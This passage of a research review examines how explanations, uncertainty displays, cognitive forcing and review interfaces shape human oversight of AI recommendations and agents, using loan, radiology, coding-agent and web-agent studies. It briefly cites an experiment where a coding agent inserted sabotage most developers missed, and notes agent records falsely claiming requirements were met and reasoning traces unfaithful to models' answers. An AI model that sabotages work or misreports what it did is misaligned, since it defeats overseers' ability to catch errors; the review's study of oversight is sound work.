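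| Scripted chat, steered | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

Every interface with explanations made people more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and the GPT-4 chat had the largest effect. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The RSR figures are rough because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, but the drop from 0.57 is large and appears in all four groups.

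People who used the dashboard or a scripted chat rated the system as more understandable and predictable than people given no explanations did, but it is less clear that they understood it better. According to the paper's abstract, the chat led to better understanding than the dashboard, but the tests showed no significant gain. People who used the GPT-4 chat were worse than the other groups with explanations at identifying the facts that most influenced the model's predictions.

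He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling of understanding something in more detail than one does. They did not measure the illusion directly, but it would explain why some people feel better informed yet resist fewer mistakes.

People with the GPT-4 chat also spent 40 minutes longer on the study than people without explanations, or about four minutes more per loan. Some of that time went to typing and waiting for replies, and the researchers required chat users to view at least two explanations per loan. Even so, a reviewer with three minutes per application would not have nearly enough time for this.

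### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from experts doing realistic work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one on site at a Siemens factory in Switzerland and one online with radiologists in the United States.

In the factory, 48 workers checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. They saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100, and could compare the board with a picture of a faultless one. About half of the workers also saw a heat map that marked where the AI suspected a defect. The 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map.

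The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a person's accuracy on faulty cases and on healthy cases, so that the two groups count equally even though faults are rare.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
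| Followed wrong predictions | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Discrimination | 80 points | 96 points | 30 points | 33 points |
| Seconds per image | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

Heat maps improved accuracy in both experiments without slowing participants down. With the heat maps, both groups did slightly better on average than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent on the circuit boards and 82.2 percent on the X-rays.

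The two groups improved in different ways. Factory workers followed more right predictions and fewer wrong ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. Radiologists followed more of both. Their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones hardly changed, and most of their gain came from accepting more of the right ones. Senoner and colleagues did not report a significance test for the rise in the share of wrong predictions that radiologists followed, from 42.3 to 49.2 percent.

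The rates for wrong predictions also depend on very few images. The AI's published accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so a different five might have given quite different results. Faults appeared in 14 percent of the images in both experiments, which is more often than in ordinary work. Workers who see a defect once in a thousand boards may look at the marked spot less carefully than the participants did.

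Senoner and colleagues stress that their participants were experts, whereas most earlier experiments used laypeople or simplified tasks. But expertise can't be the main reason the heat maps helped. When the team repeated the factory task online with people who had no experience of it, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

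A more likely reason is that the heat map tells people where to look. A worker with only a low quality score has to search the whole board, while one with a heat map can compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. As with the highlighted path through a maze, the explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check. A radiologist has no faultless copy of the X-ray for comparison and still has to decide whether a shadow at the marked spot is a lesion. That may be why the radiologists became more willing to follow the AI without getting much better at catching its errors, though no experiment has tested this directly.

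The loan experiments by Cau and Spano and by He and colleagues used the same public dataset, in which each application is a table of eleven facts. Participants had no payslips or bank statements to check those facts against, so an explanation could show them which facts had influenced the model but couldn't lead them to evidence that one of the facts was wrong.

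## Explanations by language models and the supervision of agents

Unlike a feature chart, a language model can quote documents such as payslips when it explains a recommendation. It can read a loan applicant's documents, recommend refusing the loan and write a page of reasons that refer to particular lines in them. This explanation is far longer than the one-word recommendation. It also reads as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, and it may have little to do with how the model reached the recommendation.

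Several kinds of text can serve as the explanation:

- A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its answer, while it works on the problem.
- A summary condenses the trace, and a second model may write it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users something like this instead of the raw trace, as Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.
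- A justification argues for an answer that the model has already given.
- A cited source is a document, or a passage in one, that is supposed to support a statement.
- Stated uncertainty is an estimate of how likely the answer, or some part of it, is to be wrong.

A trace may not record how the model reached its answer, although it looks more like such a record than a summary or justification does, because the model produces it before the answer. Palod and colleagues cite research in which models were not always faithful to their traces, and in which traces did not have to be meaningful for the model to answer correctly. A summary can add errors, and a justification need not resemble anything the model did.

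Whether a justification reflects what led to the model's recommendation matters less to a loan reviewer than to an engineer debugging the model. If the justification mentions an unpaid debt on page 3 of a bank statement, the reviewer can check page 3, even if something else led the model to recommend refusal. A reviewer given nothing to look up can only judge how convincing the justification sounds.

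### Raw traces and their summaries

Raw reasoning traces are hard work to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people in four groups read five questions, each with a model's answer and one kind of reasoning text. The raw traces came from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Participants rated the workload on three of the NASA-TLX scales, from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

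| Text | Mental demand | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | 4.65 | 4.58 |
| Summary of the trace | 2.87 | 2.04 |
| Justification | 2.92 | 2.42 |
| Correct steps generated by an algorithm | 2.31 | 2.42 |

The paper calls these figures medians, but medians of whole-number ratings would be whole or half numbers, so they are presumably averages. Bhambri and colleagues tested only the difference between raw traces and the algorithm's steps for significance, but the other differences are nearly as large and unlikely to be due to chance.

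Three of four smaller models answered most accurately after training on the raw traces, so a text can be very useful for training a model and still be a burden for a person to read. The experiment didn't test whether the effort of reading a trace helps people recognise a wrong answer.

### Judging answers that people cannot check

Palod and colleagues tested this. They gave 125 high school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the raw trace, a summary of it, a justification, or arguments both for and against the answer.

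False trust, in the last column below, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Discrimination is the second column minus the third.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points | 47.3% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points | 43.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points | 43.6% |
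| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, because the group that saw only the answer had more false trust than any group that saw an explanation.

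Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, or 100 percent minus false trust. Recall is the share of right answers that people accepted. If an explanation only made people more willing to accept any answer, recall would rise, but people would also accept more wrong answers, and precision would stay near 50 percent because half the answers were wrong.

People who saw only the answer had little basis for judging it and did hardly better than someone accepting answers at random, who would accept 50 percent of the wrong ones. Raw traces raised recall from about 60 to 75 percent and left acceptance of wrong answers at 54 percent, so precision rose from 53 to 58 percent. Arguments for and against the answer raised precision to 59 percent, partly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. The two displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones equally well.

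Arguments for and against still look like the safest of the five displays if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point gap between 54.0 and 46.9 percent may not be real. The arguments may also hinder people who don't need them. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the model correctly 80 percent of the time when shown only its answer and 62 percent when shown arguments for and against, though there were few such judgements.

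People said that justifications helped them understand how the model reached its answer 83 percent of the time, compared with 56.5 percent for raw traces. Yet an unhelpful trace seems to have been a useful warning. People accepted 36 percent of the answers when they found the trace unhelpful and 87 percent when they found it helpful, but they judged 67 percent of the answers correctly in the first case and 56 percent in the second. With summaries, accuracy was about the same either way, possibly because a model's trace gets harder to follow when a problem is hard for the model, and a tidy summary hides this.

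Summaries could also hide errors because people are bad at noticing what a text leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral situation each, with a model's verdict and its reasoning. In most cases the researchers had planted an error in the reasoning. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, people said yes for 69 percent of contradictions and 66 percent of invented details, but only 39 percent of omissions. They also reported an error in 16 percent of the texts that had none.

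Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made people less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Asking people about errors probably made them look harder than they normally would, so ordinary readers may miss even more errors.

### Sources and stated uncertainty

Readers can check a language model's answer against its cited sources, but checking a long answer takes time even when every statement has a link. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to make this easier. It splits the answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks claims that the papers don't support and shows relevant claims that the answer left out. The comparison interface linked each sentence to a passage, much as commercial products do.

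Twenty-six researchers from NASA used each interface for one task. They had about 20 minutes to edit a language model's 300-word draft about four papers on Mars exploration.

| Measure | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| NASA-TLX | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell, but participants edited the draft no more than before. A likely reason is that a warning about an unsupported claim doesn't supply a better one. Correcting the draft still requires finding the right passage and rewriting the sentence, and more than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. Slow software responses made this worse.

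Reliance here means how much of the draft people left unchanged. This measure can't show whether people relied on the draft appropriately, because they should leave correct sentences alone. A person could also fix the draft's one serious error by changing a single word, which would hardly change the score.

Stated uncertainty could help people decide which claims to check first. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people hard medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on each word based on how low a probability the model had assigned it. Everyone could open links or search the web.

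None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy, which was 66 percent when no uncertainty was shown and between 62 and 65 percent when it was. Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 percent. Showing a score for each step did not change agreement, but people opened fewer links, searched the web less and became less confident in their own answers.

Users seem to have relied on the scores for each step in place of outside checks, instead of using them to decide what to check. This would be an improvement if the scores were accurate, because reading them takes less effort than a web search. But the model wrote the scores itself when asked for them, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident. The shading has a different weakness, because it measures how predictable each word was to the model, and every word of a false sentence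 can be predictable.

### Supervising a coding agent

Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little help from their users, who mostly supervise. A bank might ask an agent to collect an applicant's documents, work out their income and draft a credit report, and the reviewer would see only the finished file. An early mistake may affect every later step.

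Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Results varied greatly by defect. Nine of 12 people noticed that a billing program ignored refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that a timetable program merged back-to-back classes into one.

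Most of the people who missed defects had tried to check the code:

1. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks.
2. In 40, they examined a risk related to the task's requirements. Much of the other checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work.
3. In 35, they produced evidence that revealed the defect, for example by entering a charge and an equal refund and getting a balance other than zero.
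4. In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
5. In 26, they fixed the defect. (Participants fixed the other two without such a targeted check.)

Five people had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognise it. This fits the attention account of missed errors, although they may also have misunderstood the task. More people failed at earlier steps, and neither the attention account nor the cost account explains those failures very well. Many people were willing to check, and did, but didn't know what to check for. Skill seems to help with this, since the six beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small.

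Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for signs that could warn of poor supervision as it happens. Eye movements differed between successes and failures overall, but not consistently between the same person's success and failure. Heart and breathing measures showed no difference. People who fixed a defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into the repair. Participants filled in NASA-TLX after every task, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so readers can't tell whether better supervision felt like more work.

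A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is a hint at most. The overall success rate may also be higher than it would be in ordinary work, because four of each person's six tasks had a defect and participants saw their results halfway through. One said afterwards that this had made them suspect a trap. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half and 51 percent in the second.

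### Reviewing a long record of actions

An agent that browses the web leaves a record of the pages it visits, the buttons it clicks and the reasons it gives. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The researchers used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

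In the first study, participants found the record long and repetitive and missed small errors with large effects. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways to condense the record. People recognised 39 percent of wrong answers as wrong or unproven when they used a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text with linked evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to use. The displays came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the process is what a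 flowchart shows. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, such as reading a price from the wrong page.

In the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each item to its evidence. People who correctly rejected a wrong output took 230 seconds on average with this version, compared with 271 with the plain record. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 percent.

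The published averages imply that none of this gain came from catching errors. People accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with either interface, and the new interface only stopped them from rejecting two correct ones. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong output, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The green check marks may be partly responsible. If the agent's record wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the list showed the requirement as met, which made the mistake more convincing.

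### Following several agents at once

Developers now often run several coding agents in parallel and have to keep track of what each one is doing and which is waiting for an answer. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this with a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did six small coding jobs with the tool and six without it.

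| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. The dashboard replaced bookkeeping that developers would otherwise have done in their heads. But knowing that an agent has finished doesn't help developers judge its code. The researchers confirmed that completed jobs corresponded to real changes in the code, but this light check could have missed silent defects. Developers who finish more jobs with more agents may therefore also let more defects through. Long and colleagues cite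 an experiment with over 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

A display can also help people understand what the agents are building. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live map of a project's parts that showed what the agent was changing, and gave eight others only a chat window. Both groups finished every task and scored similarly on the main test of project understanding, but those with the map showed a better grasp of how the parts were related. They also reported higher mental demand, lower effort and lower trust in the agent. The map may have given them more to think about but less to search for, though the groups were small and the results need confirming.

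### Rarer errors in longer outputs

Most of these experiments used error rates far higher than a good model's today. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose a 50 percent error rate, because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect model will be right most of the time whichever display they see. That rate is reasonable for comparing displays, but their ranking can change when errors are rare.

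In that experiment, raw traces and arguments for and against both led to about 60 percent correct judgements. If the model were right 95 percent of the time and people kept the same acceptance rates, traces would lead to 74 percent correct judgements and arguments for and against to only 67 percent, because rejecting right answers would matter more than accepting wrong ones. Accepting every answer would give 95 percent. False trust would be between 3.5 and 4.5 percent for all five displays, with differences too small for a study of 125 people to detect.

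People would not stay at those rates, because few would keep rejecting a quarter of the answers from a model that is nearly always right. They would accept more and check less, as they do with any aid that is rarely wrong. Arguments against the answer might then lose their effect, because the answer would be correct 95 times in 100 and readers would learn to skip the arguments.

Longer outputs can offset the gain in accuracy from a better model. Suppose an agent writes a credit report with 100 statements, each with an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that the report contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If a better model makes a tenth as many errors per statement but writes a report ten times as long, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 63 percent. A reviewer with time to check 100 statements could check all of the first report but only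 a tenth of the second, and so would have a one in ten chance of checking any given error in it.

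## Designing within limits on workload and trust

A reviewer who has time to check only a tenth of a long credit report needs an interface that makes each check shorter, or one that points to the statements most likely to be wrong. Either kind of help takes some attention to use. The designer's problem can be written like this:

choose the interface i with the highest Q(i), such that W(i) ≤ ceiling and D(i) ≥ floor

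Q(i) is the average quality of the decisions people make with interface i, counting serious mistakes more heavily than minor ones. W(i) is their workload and D(i) is their discrimination. The candidate interfaces should include one that shows only a recommendation and one that gives no aid.

The formula has no term for trust because a trust rating can't show whether the trust is deserved. The required minimum for discrimination limits misplaced trust based on how people behave.

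A floor can be useful even when decisions are already as good as possible, because their quality can depend on the aid staying accurate. In the earlier loan example, explanations raised final accuracy from 78 to 80 percent but made the reviewer worse at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose a new kind of applicant cuts the aid's accuracy from 80 to 60 percent, and the reviewer still switches to right and wrong advice at the same rates. Final accuracy is then 71 percent without explanations and 65 percent with them.

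### Why workload is a budget

The loan reviewer's workload is lowest when they accept every recommendation unread, but then they don't distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones at all. Effort is worthwhile if it improves decisions, as long as the reviewer has enough time and can still handle surprises. A designer should therefore treat the reviewer's capacity for work as limited and ask how each task that uses it improves decisions.

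Yatani, Sramek and Yang (2024) argue in *AI as Extraherics* that AI should sometimes increase germane load, the effort that goes into learning. They propose systems that ask questions or offer other perspectives instead of giving answers. The paper proposes a framework but does not test it, and users would still have to fit the extra effort into their working day.

### Fitting the checks into 300 minutes

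Suppose the loan reviewer needs two minutes to read each file, so reading takes 200 of the 300 minutes. A feature chart takes another 45 seconds to read, and checking the recommendation afterwards takes three minutes. A link that opens the disputed income document at the right line instead cuts the whole check to one minute.

The bank could offer either kind of help on all 100 applications or only on the 20 where the aid is least certain. Assume that those 20 applications contain 10 of the aid's 20 errors, that a check catches 70 percent of the errors in the applications checked, and that the reviewer accepts every recommendation unless a check reveals an error.

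| Design | Minutes for explanations and checks | Total minutes | Right decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart, all 100 | 375 | 575 | 94 | 70 points |
| Link, all 100 | 100 | 300 | 94 | 70 points |
| Chart, 20 least certain | 75 | 275 | 87 | 35 points |
| Link, 20 least certain | 20 | 220 | 87 | 35 points |

The chart on every application would take more than the 300 minutes available even if the reviewer never read a file, so the 94 right decisions in that row assume unlimited time. The link on every application only just fits within the 300 minutes. With the link on 20 applications, the reviewer has 80 minutes to spare but misses 13 of the 20 errors, compared with 6 if they check everything.

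### Two objections

A designer can set a workload limit for a particular job even though nobody has established a general level at which workload becomes overload. The bank knows how many minutes its reviewers have, which sets the limit on time. For mental effort, it could use the present interface as a reference and require, for example, that reviewers respond to a tone at least as quickly when using the new interface. This would stop a new display from adding to the workload unnoticed, though it wouldn't prove that the present workload is acceptable.

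The ceiling is still somewhat arbitrary, but a designer can try several to see whether the choice matters. If the bank wants to keep a tenth of the day in reserve, the ceiling is 270 minutes. The bank can then no longer include the link on all 100 applications, but it can include it on the 70 least certain. The link is better than the chart under either ceiling, so the bank can choose the link before it settles on an exact limit.

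The second objection is that the two limits can conflict. Suppose the bank wants discrimination of at least 40 points and has only the chart. After reading the files, the reviewer has 100 minutes left, enough for 26 charts and checks. If the errors outside the 20 least certain cases are evenly spread, the reviewer will catch 7 or 8 errors and discrimination will be about 38 points, so no way of using the chart will meet both limits.

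The limits are still useful because the bank can see from them that the job can't be done as planned, and that it needs a quicker check, fewer applications per reviewer or a better aid. The bank could also lower the floor, but it should then admit that the reviewer will let more errors through. Without the limits, it might add the chart and assume that someone was checking.

### Evidence that is quick to check

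The link shortens the search for a possible error. The maze and circuit-board experiments support this approach, since people caught more mistakes when the display showed them where to look and they could recognise an error on sight.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) found something similar in trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. Teams gave a first answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. But the AI systems wrote their own explanations, so those that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

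When an explanation showed coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, the AI was more likely to be correct, but players based their trust more on surface similarity and the presence of quotes. A reviewer might likewise accept a refusal because it includes a link, without opening the link.

The link also draws attention away from everything else. If the aid flags the income figure but fails to detect a forged signature, a reviewer who checks only the income will miss the forgery too. The link also requires software that can find the right line in the right document. If it often opens the wrong one, the check will again take three minutes.

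### Telling users about the aid's limits

A description of when an aid tends to fail adds very little workload, because users can read it once before they start. In theory it improves the resolution of their trust, so that they trust the aid less in situations where it does badly.

The experiment in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* only weakly supported this idea. In it, 418 UK adults rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, some got only basic information, and others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the AI's output considerably.

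Showing people this weakness had a small and inconsistent effect on how they rated individual predictions, compared with giving them only the basics. It had no reliable effect on trust questionnaire scores once the researchers accounted for pre-existing differences. Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. The experiment measured trust, not reliance, so it can't show whether people would have rejected more wrong predictions.

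The researchers concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. In the calibration scores, the set of cases accounted for about 31 percent of the variation and the introduction for about 3 percent. But most of these scores compare people's ratings with the AI's performance on the cases they saw, so the scores would differ between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. In the raw ratings of individual predictions, the set of cases accounted for about 6 percent of the variation and the introduction for about 5 percent.

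The effect may have been weak because the warning was hard to apply. A layperson who knows that blur can change the output still can't tell which of 15 photos it affects. A warning such as "less accurate for self-employed applicants" is more useful because a reviewer can see who is self-employed and focus on checking those cases.

### Asking for the user's judgement first

Cognitive forcing, such as making people answer before they see any advice, comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs also make people stop and think. Its supporters argue that people rarely examine each explanation and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of it.

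Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people. For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much each would reduce the carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

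Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one hid it until they asked. Two plain designs showed the suggestion and explanation at once. The table gives the results for picking the right ingredient to replace, followed by users' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
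|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, although people still did much worse than people with no AI on meals where the AI was wrong. It did not improve overall accuracy. When the AI was right, the averages imply that people picked the right ingredient on about 72 percent of meals with plain explanations and about 67 percent with forcing. Discrimination therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so rejecting good advice more often nearly cancelled the benefit.

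Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is limited. Of the four ratings, only complexity differed significantly between forcing and plain explanations, and the three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another on any rating. They base the trade-off on correlations in which people who trusted or liked a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Trust may have made them careless, but people who didn't notice the errors would also have had less reason to dislike the system.

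They also found that forcing improved the full decision, including the choice of the best replacement, more for people who enjoy effortful thinking than for people who don't. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on the full decision rose from 2 to 11 percent in the first group and from 3 to 6 percent in the second. Both groups improved about equally at picking the right ingredient.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing increased automation bias.

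In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. One group first had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, a second about what would happen if a key step changed, and a third about both. A fourth group was asked neither kind of question. Average workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

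Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. These questions led to significantly less overreliance than the what-if questions did, but not significantly less than no questions. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, appears to show that questions about assumptions made people less accurate than no questions did. But that analysis ranks both the groups and the tasks in the opposite order from the simple averages, so the researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards. This is a guess, but if it is correct, the result would support their conclusion.

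In the trivia tournaments, committing to an answer may have made people harder to correct. When one of the two AI teammates agreed with a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to take up a correct suggestion 64.5 percent of the time. Every team had to answer first, so Gor and colleagues couldn't compare them with teams that saw the suggestions immediately.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 loans would use 50 of the reviewer's 300 minutes, and requiring an independent first decision would take longer. Limiting the wait to the 20 least certain loans would reduce it to 10 minutes in total. If the reviewer read the file during the wait, little time would be lost, but a rule to read the file first might then work as well.

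### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller's "evaluative AI", proposed in 2023, shows people the most likely options instead of recommending one, and gives the evidence for and against each when asked. A tool for loan decisions, for example, would list reasons to approve and reasons to refuse an application without recommending either. Miller expects people to reason better when they compare options than when they react to a single answer.

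*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the part about evidence with 375 people in Germany. For each of four individuals, participants estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. The Brier score is the average squared difference between these estimates and the truth, which counts as 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25.

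| Display | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | NASA-TLX (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 | 0.264 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 | 0.275 |
| Evidence only, always shown | 0.185 | 56.4 | 0.292 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 | 0.270 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 | 0.280 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy and workload could easily be due to chance. People reliably took longer when they saw evidence of any kind than when they saw only a recommendation. With evaluative AI, the extra 10.5 seconds per loan would add up to about 18 minutes over 100 loans.

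When asked how they had decided, people with evaluative AI mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, compared with 3.1 for people with no AI. Those with evaluative AI may have relied on the system for some of their reasoning, which Miller wanted to prevent.

The test may not have been entirely fair to Miller's idea. The evidence was a list of how much each fact had raised or lowered the model's estimate, so people who weren't shown the recommendation still saw the parts of the estimate without the total. Each person also made only four estimates, and Miller intended the approach for important decisions by people who know the subject.

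A similar design had better results in an earlier test, where Le and colleagues found in 2024, according to Kornowicz, that it improved decisions about house prices without taking longer. Their participants sorted houses into three price bands using six facts, and some of the evidence was on screen from the start. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against a language model's answer also showed some promise, but the model had already given its answer.

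### On request, or only when the aid is unsure

Explaining every case takes up people's attention even when nothing is wrong. Showing explanations only on request lets people focus on the cases they doubt. It also avoids unsolicited advice, which can make people resist. But someone who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to ask for an explanation.

In Kornowicz's experiment, 57 of the 91 people who had to request the evidence opened it for every estimate, mostly clicking on both sides within a few seconds, so for them the request just added a step. The group of 91 took about five seconds less on average than people who always saw the evidence, but neither this difference nor the difference in accuracy was significant.

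Buçinca and colleagues count explanations on request as a form of forcing, and forcing designs as a group reduced overreliance. However, people in their study had to press a button to see the recommendation as well as the explanation. In most products the recommendation would stay in view, so people could accept it without pressing the button. Rajhans tested a design closer to this with security analysts, who were most accurate with a confidence display and text on request, but the study was very small.

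The aid could instead give explanations only when its confidence is low. This saves the most time, but it depends on confidence being low in the cases where the aid is wrong. We assumed that the 20 loans with the lowest confidence contained half the errors. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, they would contain about 4 errors, the reviewer would catch about 3 of them, and discrimination would fall from 35 points to 14. The bank can test the assumption on old applications before it builds anything.

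Gor and colleagues found that when players and AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence did little better than chance. Reviewers most need the confidence score to be right when they disagree with the AI. The systems in the study used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

With selective display, a reviewer who sees explanations only on doubtful cases may also take a missing explanation to mean that the aid is right. Buçinca and colleagues included a mild version of selective display, a confidence message that appeared only when the AI was unsure, and it made no significant difference compared with the explanation alone. A bank that uses selective display could add a few random checks of confident recommendations, which would also show whether the confidence scores are still reliable.

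### Adapting explanations to measured workload

An interface could also shorten its explanations when the user is overloaded. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system for emergency response. Sensors would record brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. A model would estimate workload, stress and emotion from these signals, and then estimate trust. The system would use the estimates to adjust the timing, detail and form of its explanations.

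Nobody has tested this proposal. Vogl and colleagues tested a system that responds to estimated workload by changing who does each task, but it did not change what the explanations contained. Fernando and colleagues cite research by Paleja and colleagues in which adjusting the detail of explanations helped novices under load but could frustrate experts.

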